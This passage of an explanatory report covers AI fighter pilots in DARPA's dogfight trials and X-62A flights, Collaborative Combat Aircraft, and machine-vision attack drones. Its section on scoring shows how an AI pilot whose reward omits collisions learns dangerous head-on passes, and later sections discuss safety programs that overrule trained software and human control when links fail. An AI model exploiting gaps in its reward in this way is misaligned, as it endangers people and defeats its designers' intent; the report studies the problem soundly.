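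Falco's main tactic was to turn straight towards its opponent, fire as the two aircraft flew at each other and veer away at the last moment. The Center for Public Integrity reported that Falco sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision in the earlier rounds. Air Force training rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other or to fire guns from more than 135 degrees off the target's tail, where 180 degrees is head-on. The Navy also bans shots from the front in training. Such shots risk a collision, and a pilot who destroys an enemy at very short range may also fly into the debris.

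A head-on gunshot is difficult for a human pilot even when the rules allow it. The Navy commander estimated that the target would be in range for about three seconds, and in that time the pilot must aim, judge the shot, fire and avoid the other aircraft. Falco could do this repeatedly, which Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, credited to its smooth control. Falco adjusted its controls only about ten times a second, while many rivals seemed to do so fifty times. When Falco and Lockheed's AI pilot pointed at each other, Lockheed's aim slipped off target for fractions of a second and Falco kept scoring.

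The simulator favoured the software in several ways. The AI pilots had perfect information about their opponents, whereas a real pilot has to find and follow an enemy by eye or with imperfect sensors. The Royal Aeronautical Society's *Artificial Intelligence and air combat* points out that there were no missiles, radars, wingmen or other threats. Banger did not have to endure the forces of hard turns, but he also lost the physical feel of the aircraft. The rules favoured him in one respect, because he could adapt between fights while the AI pilots were not allowed to learn during the event. He lasted longer in each successive round, and in the last one he took the fight down towards the minimum altitude. Heron's earlier versions had gone below that limit in almost half of their defensive fights, but Falco stayed above it.

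It is unclear how much of Falco's victory came from ignoring the training rules. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*, Banger thought Falco had exploited habits that the rules build into pilots. But Falco also benefited from precise aiming and perfect information. To separate these causes, DARPA would have needed to repeat the five fights with the 500-foot rule in force, and again with realistic errors in Falco's data.

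Five wins are still reasonable evidence that Falco was better under these conditions, because if the two had been evenly matched, Falco would have won all five only about once in 32 tries. APL also controlled the simulator, so Heron could not choose the conditions. The match therefore counts as an instrumented test, the third grade of evidence, but it tested only skill in a simulator against one person. ACE's manager, Colonel Daniel Javorsek, said the result came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers" (Fortune, 2020).

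### A missing penalty

The way an AI pilot is scored can lead to dangerous head-on passes that nobody intended. In an example with invented numbers, the AI earns 10 points for each second in which it hits the opponent. In a head-on pass, it can turn away after one second of hits and earn 10 points, or hold its aim for two seconds, earn 20 points and pass very close. One in 20 of these close passes ends in a collision.

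| What the score includes | Turn away early | Hold the aim | Behaviour learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits only | 10 | 20 | Holds the aim |
| Hits, and −100 for a collision | 10 | 20 − 5 = 15 | Holds the aim |
| Hits, and −300 for a collision | 10 | 20 − 15 = 5 | Turns away |
| Hits, and −15 for any pass within 500 feet | 10 | 20 − 15 = 5 | Turns away |

With no penalty, holding the aim scores twice as many points, so training makes it more and more common. A collision penalty changes the AI pilot's behaviour only if it exceeds 200 points. A penalty of 100 points cancels ten seconds of hits, but it applies to only one close pass in 20, so it lowers the score by an average of 5 points per close pass.

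The software learns more easily from a penalty for every close pass than from a penalty only for crashes, because crashes are rare. But penalising close passes could create another weakness, since an opponent who discovered the penalty could fly straight at the AI pilot to make it turn away.

Lockheed's score had a gap of this kind. It penalized getting too close only for the network that tried to get behind the opponent, and only to prevent overshooting. The two shooting networks and the network that chose which network to use had no such penalty. Pope and colleagues note that the shooting networks' main aiming score also ignored the direction of attack, so they learned to attack from any side, including head-on. Under the simulator's rules, an aircraft lost only by taking too much damage or flying too low, so a collision did not count as a loss.

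Whether this was a mistake depends on the purpose. The contest rewarded damage, and the AI pilots were good at causing it. The owner of a cheap uncrewed aircraft might accept a 5 per cent chance of a collision in exchange for a kill, and Banger said he would "love to have" an autonomous aircraft take the head-on shot. The same behaviour would be unacceptable in an F-16 with people on board, the kind of full-size jet in which DARPA ultimately wanted to test the software.

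### The X-62A

DARPA had planned to test the AI pilots on small uncrewed aircraft before trying them on a full-size jet. It skipped that stage because the Air Force Test Pilot School, at Edwards Air Force Base in California, already had the X-62A. This two-seat F-16, also called VISTA, can imitate the handling of other aircraft. Engineers had recently given it a system that passes flight data to experimental software and turns the software's commands into control movements.

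AI pilots first flew the X-62A in early December 2022. EpiSci, PhysicsAI, APL and Shield AI, which had bought Heron the year before, each supplied one of the pilots, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). They flew against simulated opponents with simulated weapons, from various starting positions. The tests took 17 hours, according to Trimble's *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A*. A safety pilot was on board to take over if anything went wrong.

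DARPA's manager for this phase, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said the team had no major problems but found "some differences" from the simulator. He did not say what they were. Such differences are common because a simulator only approximates the aircraft, the air and the delay between a command and its effect. If a jet is turning at 15 degrees per second and its controls respond a tenth of a second later than in training, its nose will be about 1.5 degrees from the position the software predicted, enough to miss the contest's gun cone.

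Lockheed's team found that the same networks, given the same inputs, produced slightly different numbers on a different type of graphics processor. The differences were in about the sixth decimal place, but over thousands of control movements they added up and turned some wins into losses. The engineers solved this problem by cutting off the extra decimals, but that fix does not work for turbulence or sensor noise. A common remedy is to vary the simulated aircraft and its data at random during training, so that the AI pilot does not depend on one exact version of the physics. Pope and colleagues planned to try this before moving to real aircraft.

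DARPA also wanted to know how much pilots would trust the software. At the University of Iowa, Air Force test pilots flew L-29 training jets fitted with sensors that recorded their physical responses. Researchers used the recordings to judge whether a pilot trusted the AI to handle the dogfight while he concentrated on other tasks. Trust is useful only if the software is reliable, and too much trust leads to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

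An AI pilot first fought a crewed F-16 over Edwards in September 2023. This was ahead of the schedule set by Mark Esper, who as Secretary of Defense had promised a contest between full-size aircraft in 2024, according to DARPA slides published by NDIA, an American defence-industry association. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, counts 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software.

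The testers began with defensive manoeuvres, in which the AI pilot tries to escape an attacker, then let it attack, and finally set up nose-to-nose fights between the two aircraft. Kohler does not explain the order, but defensive fights were probably the safest place to start because the human pilot does the chasing and can break off.

In the nose-to-nose fights, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. That distance is four times the minimum in the training rules and much greater than in the simulator passes. But if 1,200 miles per hour was their combined speed, they were about 1.1 seconds from meeting. A safety pilot who waited to see whether the AI pilot would turn away would have had almost no time to react.

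The safety pilots could switch off the AI pilot independently of its software, but Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. This is good evidence that the AI pilots behaved predictably in these fights, though it does not cover the other test flights. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that, according to a DARPA video, the X-62A also never broke the human norms for safe flight. If so, these AI pilots flew under very different constraints from Falco.

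### Software limits

The ACE team added safety algorithms to the AI pilots and sometimes changed the flight software within a day. It has not published those algorithms in detail, but a separate project on the same aircraft shows how such algorithms can work. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sits between the pilot, human or AI, and the controls.

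The program continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft began an escape manoeuvre immediately. In these tests the manoeuvre was a level turn through 180 degrees. If the aircraft could complete the turn with plenty of room, the pilot's commands go through unchanged. As the margin shrinks, the program mixes in the commands for the escape:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × escape command

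Here λ rises from 0, when the pilot has full control, to 1, when the program does. Suppose the pilot rolls towards a forbidden area at 40 degrees per second, and the escape turn requires rolling away at 20 degrees per second. With λ at 0.25, the aircraft still rolls towards the area, but at 25 degrees per second. With λ at 0.75, it rolls away at 5 degrees per second.

The program has to act well before the boundary because a fast aircraft needs a lot of room to turn. The radius of a level turn is *v*²/(*g* tan φ), where *v* is the speed, *g* is gravitational acceleration and φ is the bank angle. At 200 metres per second and 60 degrees of bank, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres. An aircraft flying straight at the boundary therefore has to start turning at least that far away, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the turn.

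Singletary and colleagues tested the program on five flights in September 2024. A human pilot flew the X-62A and deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, airspace and g-load, the force of acceleration on the aircraft and its crew. The aircraft stayed within its altitude and airspace limits, but its g-load briefly exceeded the limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft did not respond to commands instantly. The team counted all 14 tests as successes, which seems fair, but the overshoots show that a mathematical guarantee depends on an accurate model of the aircraft.

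No AI pilot flew in those tests. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a simulation in which a neural network trained by reinforcement learning flew a model of the X-62A, and similar software steered it away from another aircraft.

Separate limits partly solve the problem of the missing penalty. The designers do not have to assign a penalty to every danger, because a program that engineers wrote by hand can overrule the trained software. But they still have to think of each danger and write a limit for it. An AI pilot that trained without the limits may also keep attempting maneuvers that exceed them, so that the safety program does much of the flying.

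### Secret results and long-range combat

Officials refused to give the win–loss record of the 2023 dogfights for "national security" reasons, Breaking Defense reported. Hefron said that asking who won did not capture the nuance of the tests. This is a reasonable point about a safety programme, but without the record, outsiders cannot tell whether Falco's superiority in the simulator carried over to real flight.

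Fortune (2024) reported in May that about two dozen similar flights had followed the first dogfight, and that some versions of the software were already beating human pilots. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, put the AI roughly level with pilots who had 2,000 to 3,000 hours of experience, according to Sandboxx News' *The Air Force’s dogfighting AI is already roughly equal in skill*. Neither report lists the fights, starting positions or opponents. The evidence that AI pilots can fly a fighter safely through a mock dogfight is therefore at the third grade, but the evidence that they win is still at the first.

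The public accounts also leave out how the AI pilots got the other F-16's position. In the simulator, they received their opponent's exact position. The other F-16 could have sent its position by radio during the flights, which would have given the software nearly the same advantage, but an enemy would not do that. If the X-62A used such a link, the flights tested the software's control of the aircraft much more thoroughly than its ability to fight with uncertain information.

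Even a published victory would be little evidence of how well an AI pilot would fight with long-range missiles. The simulated gun reached less than a kilometre, while modern air-to-air missiles can reach targets tens of kilometres away. At those distances a pilot must detect and identify aircraft with sensors that the enemy is trying to deceive, coordinate with others, and decide when to fire and when to retreat. Falco's greatest strength was quick, precise aiming, which matters much less when the missile steers itself.

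Long-range combat is also harder to learn by trial and error, because more time passes between a decision and its result. Lockheed's flight-control networks acted 50 times a second, and a reward lost 1 per cent of its value with each step of delay. A hit ten seconds later therefore counted for about 0.7 per cent of its full value, and a missile hit a minute after the decision to fire would have counted for almost nothing. Designers can reduce this discount or have the software make decisions less often, but it is still hard to tell which of many earlier actions led to the result. The simulator must also model enemy missiles, radars and jammers, whose real performance is usually secret.

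ACE continued its demonstrations into 2024, according to DARPA's *ACE*. A later DARPA programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, is for fights beyond visual range between groups of aircraft. The Air Force has also planned to give the X-62A a radar, which would let an AI pilot work with the imperfect data that a real fighter collects.

The X-62A is one of a kind, so the Air Force started a project called VENOM to adapt more F-16s for AI tests. Breaking Defense reported in April 2024 that these aircraft would complement the X-62A and were not meant to replace crewed F-16s in combat squadrons.

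As of April 2024, there was no way to certify an aircraft whose flight controls depend on machine learning, which is an obstacle to wider use. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, raised the problem. Certification normally requires engineers to show how a system will behave in all the conditions in which it is allowed to fly, and they cannot determine that from a network's weights. A separate program that enforces a few written safety limits could help, because engineers can analyse those limits more easily than the whole network. That analysis would show only that the aircraft stays within the limits, not that it fights well.

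Javorsek said in 2020 that even a perfect AI pilot would take about ten years to reach a combat F-15 or F-16. He expected the technology to appear first in uncrewed aircraft, and the Air Force is now developing uncrewed jets to fly alongside its crewed fighters.

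## Uncrewed combat aircraft that fly with crewed fighters

The US Air Force plans to buy about 1,000 uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), that will fly with its crewed fighters and carry extra missiles for them. It ordered two types into production in June 2026. Russia developed a much heavier aircraft for a similar job, the S-70 Okhotnik ("Hunter"), and lost one over Ukraine in October 2024. American officials insist that a person will decide when a CCA fires, but they have said much less about what it will do if jamming cuts its link to that person.

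### Two layers of software

The software in such an aircraft has two main layers. The lower one, flight control, keeps the aircraft flying. It moves the control surfaces to carry out commands such as "turn left at 4 g", and limits any command that would stall or overstress the aircraft. The upper layer, which the Air Force calls mission autonomy, turns a task such as "patrol this area" into a route, a plan for the sensors and a stream of flight commands. A person on the ground or in another aircraft sets the tasks.

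A pilot who wants a closer look at an unknown aircraft marks it on a display and orders the collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) to intercept it, rather than steering the CCA directly. The mission software calculates where the two paths could meet and sends a heading to flight control, which banks the CCA. If the unknown aircraft turns, the mission software calculates a new meeting point without further input from the pilot.

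The Air Force buys mission software separately from the aircraft. It owns the standard for how the two exchange data, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, so it can change the software without changing the airframe. By February 2026, Collins Aerospace's mission software was flying on General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Shield AI's was flying on Anduril's YFQ-44A, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*. Shield AI bought Heron, whose AI pilot won the AlphaDogfight Trials.

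General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* describes one of these early tests. An operator switched on the autonomy mode from a ground console and then sent commands to the aircraft. Military Embedded Systems, citing the company's statement, reported that the commands were mission-level and that the flight lasted more than four hours.

The limits enforced by flight control reduce the effects of some errors in the mission software. But flight control cannot check whether the task makes sense. If the mission software mistook an airliner for a bomber, flight control would still steer the aircraft towards it.

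The Air Force hasn't said in its announcements how much of the mission software consists of rules written by engineers and how much was learned in training. But on 25 July 2023 the Air Force Research Laboratory let machine-learned AI software fly a Kratos XQ-58A Valkyrie, a small experimental uncrewed jet, for three hours over a test range in Florida. The software had trained in simulation for millions of hours and had flown on the X-62A. The laboratory said the software solved a "tactically relevant" problem in flight, without saying what the problem was, and that the flight proved a multilayer safety framework. The flight was an instrumented test, but the public account doesn't include enough detail to show how difficult the task was.

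### From first flight to production

The two CCA designs went from first flight to a production order in less than a year.

| | YFQ-42A (General Atomics) | YFQ-44A (Anduril) |
|---|---|---|
| First flight | August 2025 | October 2025 |
| Mission software in early tests | Collins Aerospace | Shield AI |
| Where it carries missiles | Internal bay or under the wings | Under the wings |
| Production order | June 2026 | June 2026 |
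| First missile launch | November 2026 | July 2026 |

The first-flight dates come from TWZ's *USAF Orders Both General Atomics’ FQ-42 And Anduril’s FQ-44 Into Production*. The letter Y marks a prototype, so the production aircraft are the FQ-42A and FQ-44A.

In June the Air Force planned to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, on the way to about 1,000, according to its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. By September the target had risen to at least 500 by 2032, according to Trevithick's *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (2026). These figures are plans, and the June contract covers only the first three production lots. General Atomics was still building its aircraft with its own money while government funding plans advanced, according to Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*.

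The price is secret. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter purchases, said it meets or beats the goal of one-third of the cost of an F-35, or less than about $30 million per aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. At $30 million each, 500 aircraft would cost $15 billion. The price may not include the mission software, which the Air Force licenses separately.

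Six companies can sell that software: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins and Shield AI. The Air Force is funding Anduril, Collins and Shield AI through the first of two six-month rounds of competition, and it plans to choose one main supplier by summer 2027. A supplier will receive its full licence fee only if the software gives operators the combat capability they need.

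### The crash of April 2026

A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in California on 6 April 2026. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. So the fault was in flight control, the older and better understood of the two layers, rather than in the software that plans missions.

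The fighter autopilot was new. In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026), company president David Alexander says it had flown about 43 sorties. General Atomics' standard autopilot had flown close to 700,000, but on slow drones that do little hard manoeuvring. He calls the new one an inversion autopilot, which uses a mathematical model of the aircraft to calculate the control movements needed to produce a given motion. A wrong number in the model therefore leads to a wrong control movement.

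An example with invented numbers shows how much a small error can matter. A 3-tonne jet needs about 29,000 newtons of lift to stay level. If its centre of gravity is 10 centimetres from where the software places it, the lift twists the aircraft with an unexpected 2,900 newton-metres. With a moment of inertia (its resistance to being turned) of 10,000 kg·m², the nose accelerates at 2,900/10,000 = 0.29 radians per second squared. After one second, it is swinging at about 17 degrees per second. The autopilot will correct some of this, but just after take-off the aircraft has very little height in which to recover. General Atomics hasn't published how its error developed.

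The Air Force paused the YFQ-42A's flights until 21 May, when the aircraft resumed flying with corrected software. Helfrich told Breaking Defense that the response to the crash supported the policy of accepting risk in testing instead of in operations. This argument has some merit, since an uncrewed prototype can crash without killing a pilot, and engineers can fix a fault they find in April 2026 before a squadron encounters it in 2030. However, 43 flights provide few chances to find such faults.

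### Who fires the missile

The YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert in July 2026, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (15 July 2026). The team had first flown the aircraft with inert missiles to see how it handled with the extra weight, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCAs Start Carrying Inert Missiles, Live Fire Shots Expected Later This Year* reported in February. The team then checked the data link between aircraft and missile, and whether the aircraft carried out operators' commands exactly in a simulated environment.

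The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes the missile's target as "digital", which presumably means a simulated aircraft. The test is therefore good evidence that the YFQ-44A can launch a missile on command, but not that it can find and identify an enemy.

According to the same announcement, "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons", and only a human operator may decide to release a weapon. But General Dale White, the Pentagon official responsible for the programme, adds that the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

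These statements are compatible if the pilot chooses the target and approves the shot, and the software then flies the aircraft to a good launch position, waits until the target is in range, checks the missile and releases it. Whether the CCA is semi-autonomous depends on what the "parameters" may be. An order to fire at one particular aircraft within the next two minutes would keep it semi-autonomous, but an order to fire at any fighter of a certain type inside a certain area would make it an autonomous weapon. The Air Force calls the aircraft semi-autonomous, which suggests the first kind of order, but its announcement doesn't list the orders a pilot may give.

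In November the YFQ-42A also fired an AIM-120 from its internal bay. Rogoway (2026) explains in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* that carrying missiles inside keeps the aircraft's radar signature small, which could help it survive close to enemy defences.

### A mission with a broken link

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an F-22 pilot sees an unidentified aircraft 100 kilometres from a CCA and orders the CCA to intercept it. Before take-off, people have programmed the CCA with the area where it may fly, the fuel it must keep in reserve, and what to do if it loses its link. The CCA and the unidentified aircraft fly towards each other at 250 metres per second each, so the gap shrinks by 30 kilometres a minute.

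After one minute, with 70 kilometres to go, jamming cuts the link. The pilot has ordered an intercept but hasn't approved a shot. The CCA no longer receives the F-22's radar picture. If its own sensors already have the other aircraft in view, the CCA can keep following it. Otherwise it has only the aircraft's last known position. After *t* seconds without the link, the aircraft could be anywhere within 250 × *t* metres of that position. This circle has a radius of 15 kilometres and covers about 700 square kilometres after one minute, and its area is four times as large after two. If a second aircraft is in the circle, the CCA's sensors may find that aircraft instead, and its software may mistake it for the one the pilot marked.

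The software could **continue** the intercept without firing. If the link comes back, the CCA will be in position and the pilot can decide whether to fire. But the CCA may fly deeper into the jamming, or towards a border the pilot would have told it to avoid.

The CCA could **return** to base or to an agreed meeting point. This is the safest choice for anyone it might attack by mistake. But if every CCA does this, an enemy can make them all leave by switching on a jammer, and the F-22 loses its extra missiles when it needs them.

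Or it could **wait**, circling where the link is likely to recover. Fuel limits how long this can last:

waiting time = (fuel on board − fuel to get home − reserve) / fuel burned per minute

The CCA can wait for 20 minutes if it has 1,000 kilograms of fuel on board, needs 500 to get home, keeps 200 in reserve and burns 15 each minute. It is also an easy target while it flies in circles.

The example becomes harder to judge if the pilot approved the shot ten seconds before the jamming began. A human has selected the target, so firing could still count as semi-autonomous. But the other aircraft may since have turned away or shown itself to be civilian, and the pilot can't withdraw the approval. Designers could make an approval expire after a short time, or cancel it if the CCA loses sight of the target even briefly. Either rule would prevent some mistaken shots but also some good ones.

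| Choice after the link fails | What the Pentagon has settled in public |
|---|---|
| Attack a target that nobody selected | Ruled out for a semi-autonomous aircraft |
| Attack a target the pilot approved earlier | Unclear |
| Follow the target without firing | Not stated |
| Return or wait | Not stated |

The first answer follows from the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, and the 2012 version stated it explicitly for uncrewed platforms that lose communications. The second is unclear because the Air Force also says that a human operator keeps command and control of the aircraft "at all times". While the link is down, that can be true only if orders given beforehand count as control. The last two answers are probably in classified plans or left to commanders, which is reasonable, since an enemy who knew them could exploit them. But the software's role matters most when the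 link is down, and outsiders can't check how much it decides then.

### The Okhotnik

Russia's Okhotnik, designed by Sukhoi, is a tailless jet about as heavy as a crewed fighter. It first flew on 3 August 2019, for about 20 minutes, and the Russian defence ministry said an operator controlled it. On 27 September it flew for more than half an hour with a Su-57, a crewed fighter also made by Sukhoi. According to the ministry, the Okhotnik flew in "automated mode" and practised extending the fighter's radar coverage so that the Su-57 could aim long-range weapons from beyond the reach of air defences.

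The ministry released film of both flights, which is second-grade evidence that the Okhotnik could fly, including alongside a fighter. "Automated mode" might mean only that it followed a route engineers had programmed before take-off. Russian state news agencies later reported, citing unnamed sources, trials with bombs and dummy air-to-air missiles, and plans for one Su-57 to direct several Okhotniks. None of this shows that the Okhotnik has mission software comparable to the American kind, or that it can select a target.

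On 5 October 2024 an Okhotnik crashed near Kostiantynivka, in Ukrainian-held territory in eastern Ukraine. Video from the ground appears to show one jet firing a missile at another ahead of it, and photographs of the wreckage match the Okhotnik's distinctive shape. Ukrainian officials and outside analysts concluded that a Russian fighter, perhaps a Su-57, had shot it down. The most common explanation is that its operators had lost control of it and the fighter's pilot wanted to keep it out of Ukrainian hands. Russia has not confirmed this, and the pilot could also have fired by mistake.

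If the common explanation is right, the Okhotnik lost its link to its operators, and neither its instructions nor its software brought it back. Jamming, a broken radio or a flight-control fault like the YFQ-42A's could have caused this. The wreckage, reportedly with the remains of a glide bomb, is good evidence that Russia flew the aircraft armed over a battlefield. It is almost no help in judging the aircraft's autonomy, because a remotely piloted Okhotnik would have left the same debris.

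### Cheaper aircraft, busier pilots

The best argument for these aircraft is that they add missiles to a fight without adding pilots. The Air Force could buy about three CCAs for the price of one F-35 and send them ahead of its crewed fighters, where losses are most likely. Losing a CCA costs up to $30 million, but no pilot is killed or captured. Whether that also calms a crisis is disputed. An enemy has to deal with every CCA that might be carrying a missile, and may use up expensive missiles doing so.

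Three CCAs still don't replace an F-35, which carries more capable sensors and a pilot who can judge an unclear situation without a radio link. The CCAs also need crews, spare parts and runways. Shephard Media's *Industry makes strides on CCA programme* reports that in early April 2026 an Air Force unit practised keeping them supplied and flying under threat. It also reports a budget request of nearly $1 billion for the programme.

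The most serious doubt is about communications, because using the extra missiles and keeping human control both depend on a radio link that a capable enemy will attack. Narrow radio beams are harder to jam than broadcasts in all directions, and the link is shorter when a CCA flies near its fighter. But the link weakens as the CCA flies further ahead, which is where it protects the pilot best.

Testing is a more immediate concern. The Air Force ordered production a month before a CCA first fired a missile and about a year before it will choose the main mission software. This is less reckless than ordering an untested airframe, because the software can be updated after delivery. But three competing programs on two aircraft make six combinations, and a common standard that lets each program exchange data with each aircraft doesn't show that the combination behaves well in a fight.

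The pilot's workload is the least tested part of flying CCAs with crewed fighters. The Air Force intends the single-seat F-22 to be the first fighter to control CCAs, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports that in October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave broad orders in flight to just one CCA, a YFQ-44A, whose software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. If each CCA needed five seconds of attention every half-minute, two would take a third of the pilot's time and four would take two-thirds, on top of flying the F-22 and watching for enemies.

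More capable mission software would leave fewer decisions to the pilot and make more of them itself. Automation bias is also a risk if a busy pilot approves shots after a glance at the display. Both CCA types were due to fly alongside the Air Force's existing aircraft in the Emerald Flag exercise in December 2026.

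## Drones that finish an attack on a target a human has chosen

Some attack drones can complete their dive after jamming has cut the radio link. An operator watching the drone's video marks an object, and machine-vision software steers the drone towards it for the last few hundred metres, which is called terminal guidance. Because a person still chooses the target, the drone is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Russia launches thousands of these drones in Ukraine, and the United States has bought similar ones under a programme called Replicator.

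### How software follows a marked object

Video is a series of still pictures, called frames, typically about 30 a second. When the operator marks an object, the software stores the small patch of image around it. In the next frame, it compares that patch with those near the old position, moves the mark to the best match, and steers the drone toward it.

One simple measure of similarity is the sum of squared differences in brightness, where a lower sum means a closer match. Real patches have hundreds or thousands of pixels, but this invented example uses four to show how the method works and fails. The stored patch has brightnesses of 200, 180, 40 and 60.

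| What the camera sees | Brightness | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|
| The marked truck, one frame later | 190, 175, 50, 65 | 250 |
| A pile of debris next to it | 170, 160, 70, 80 | 2,600 |
| The marked truck behind thin smoke | 150, 140, 90, 100 | 8,200 |

In clear air the truck is by far the closest match. Once smoke drifts across it, the debris matches better and the mark jumps to the debris. This happens even though the arithmetic is correct, because some part of the picture is always the closest match, even if it is a poor one. Designers can set a limit on the mismatch, such as 2,000, above which the software treats the object as lost. A strict limit prevents many jumps, but the drone may then stop tracking the truck whenever a shadow falls on it.

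The stored patch also has to change during the dive, because an object looks twice as large each time the distance halves. Many trackers therefore regularly replace it with a newer one. If the mark is slightly off centre, the new patch includes a strip of road, the next one includes more, and the software may eventually follow the road instead of the target.

Tracking software can follow an object without identifying what it is. Target recognition software would give two similar trucks the same label, so the label alone does not show which one the operator marked. A drone with both can use recognition to check the tracker. This would detect a switch from a truck to a pile of debris, but not from one truck to another.

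Trackers also need a detailed enough image of the target. If a camera spreads 640 pixels across a 90-degree view, a 6-metre truck appears about 4 pixels wide at 500 metres and 19 at 100 metres. One Ukrainian manufacturer reported that the cameras on small piloted drones could not recognise targets 500 metres away, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). The link to the operator therefore has to last until the drone is fairly close to its target. The head of another Ukrainian company complained that Russia had put its jammers along the front line instead of near the targets, which made it hard to keep a connection from launch.

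### Lancet

The Lancet, a Russian loitering munition with two sets of X-shaped wings, is made by ZALA, part of the Kalashnikov group. Russian forces began using Lancets with machine vision in the second half of 2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War, a research organisation in Washington.

Defence Blog's *Ukraine raises concerns over AI-powered “Lancet” drone* describes film of an attack on a rocket launcher near Toretsk that October. The operator holds the launcher inside a large square on the screen, a green border appears with the words "target acquired", and the crosshair stays on the launcher until impact. Defence Blog thought the film more likely showed tracking that still relied on the operator than the "autonomous target identification" claimed for it. The film supports this, since the operator had the launcher in view before the software locked on.

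Such films are poor evidence of what a drone does without a link, because its camera can send pictures only while the link works. When the software finishes an attack alone, nobody sees it unless a second drone films it.

*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in April 2026, lists later claims about the Lancet. The drone reportedly has better sensors for bad weather, and neural networks retrained on more and better images, which let it recognise many types of vehicle and aim at their weak points. Aiming at a particular part of a tank would require the software to recognise the tank, which a simple tracker cannot do. This is still not target selection, because a person has already chosen the tank.

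ZALA has also credited Lancets with hitting fast Ukrainian sea drones. Ukrainian technical specialists told CSIS they doubted that software had flown the final approach in the attack they examined, because the flight path and manoeuvres in the footage looked like a human pilot's. This evidence is indirect, since a person and tracking software can both fly a clean dive. But ZALA discloses so little about its military software that there are no test data to check the specialists' opinion against.

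In an interview, a Lancet operator said that near the end of an attack he can switch on a feature called "Ira", which "takes over and does the job", even against fast armoured vehicles. CSIS links this feature to IRRA, ZALA's civilian software for finding fires, floods and faults in energy installations in drone video. The link is plausible but rests largely on the similar names. The civilian software flags things for a person to look at, which is quite different from steering a drone into a target.

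A person selects the target, whatever Ira does. In the sequence CSIS describes, a reconnaissance drone sends video to a ground control station, where a person selects a target and sends the target's coordinates and picture to the Lancet. CSIS calls this a human-in-the-loop arrangement.

Ukraine's military intelligence agency, GUR, described even less automation in March 2026. It said that pilots must steer the Lancet in real time and that Russia was "trying to introduce elements of autonomous guidance", according to Euromaidan Press' *GUR*. This is hard to reconcile with 2023 footage of a tracking box. The agency may have examined a different version, or it may have used "autonomous guidance" to mean navigation by comparing the ground with stored images, which Euromaidan Press thinks Russia is testing on the Lancet.

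### Molniya

The Molniya ("Lightning") is a much cruder aircraft made of foam and plywood. Volunteer engineers first built it in garage workshops, and reports of its use in combat began in May 2024. The Russian state then paid for mass production. According to CSIS, every version now in mass production comes with basic machine vision.

The operator locks the drone on to a target, and the software tracks it by its contrast and movement, without classifying it as a tank, a truck or anything else. If jamming cuts the link, the drone continues the attack. This method is similar to the simple tracker described above and probably has the same weakness, since a passing car also has contrast and movement.

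CSIS estimates that the Molniya originally cost about $300, that a version with better optics and a satellite link costs about $5,000, and that a Lancet costs about $50,000. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and about 400 Lancets. Even at $5,000 each, the Molniyas would have cost about $11 million in total, compared with about $20 million for the Lancets.

CSIS concludes that cheap and sufficiently reliable drones have the advantage over sophisticated ones. That depends on how many of them hit:

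cost per hit = price of one drone / share of drones that hit

If 40 per cent of Lancets hit their targets, each hit costs $125,000. A Molniya costs $5,000, a tenth of the price of a Lancet, so it would be cheaper per hit if more than 4 per cent of them succeeded. CSIS does not give hit rates, and the two drones may not do the same damage. A designer who expects most of these cheap drones to fail also has little reason to pay for a computer that can recognise a tank.

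### The June 2025 assessment and what followed

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that drones with machine vision were "not fully AI-enabled", because they could not distinguish targets by themselves and still relied on people. The institute uses "AI" for work that would otherwise need human intelligence, such as selecting targets, and "machine learning" for narrow tasks such as locking on. Its judgement was therefore mainly about who identifies and selects the target, rather than whether the drones contained trained software.

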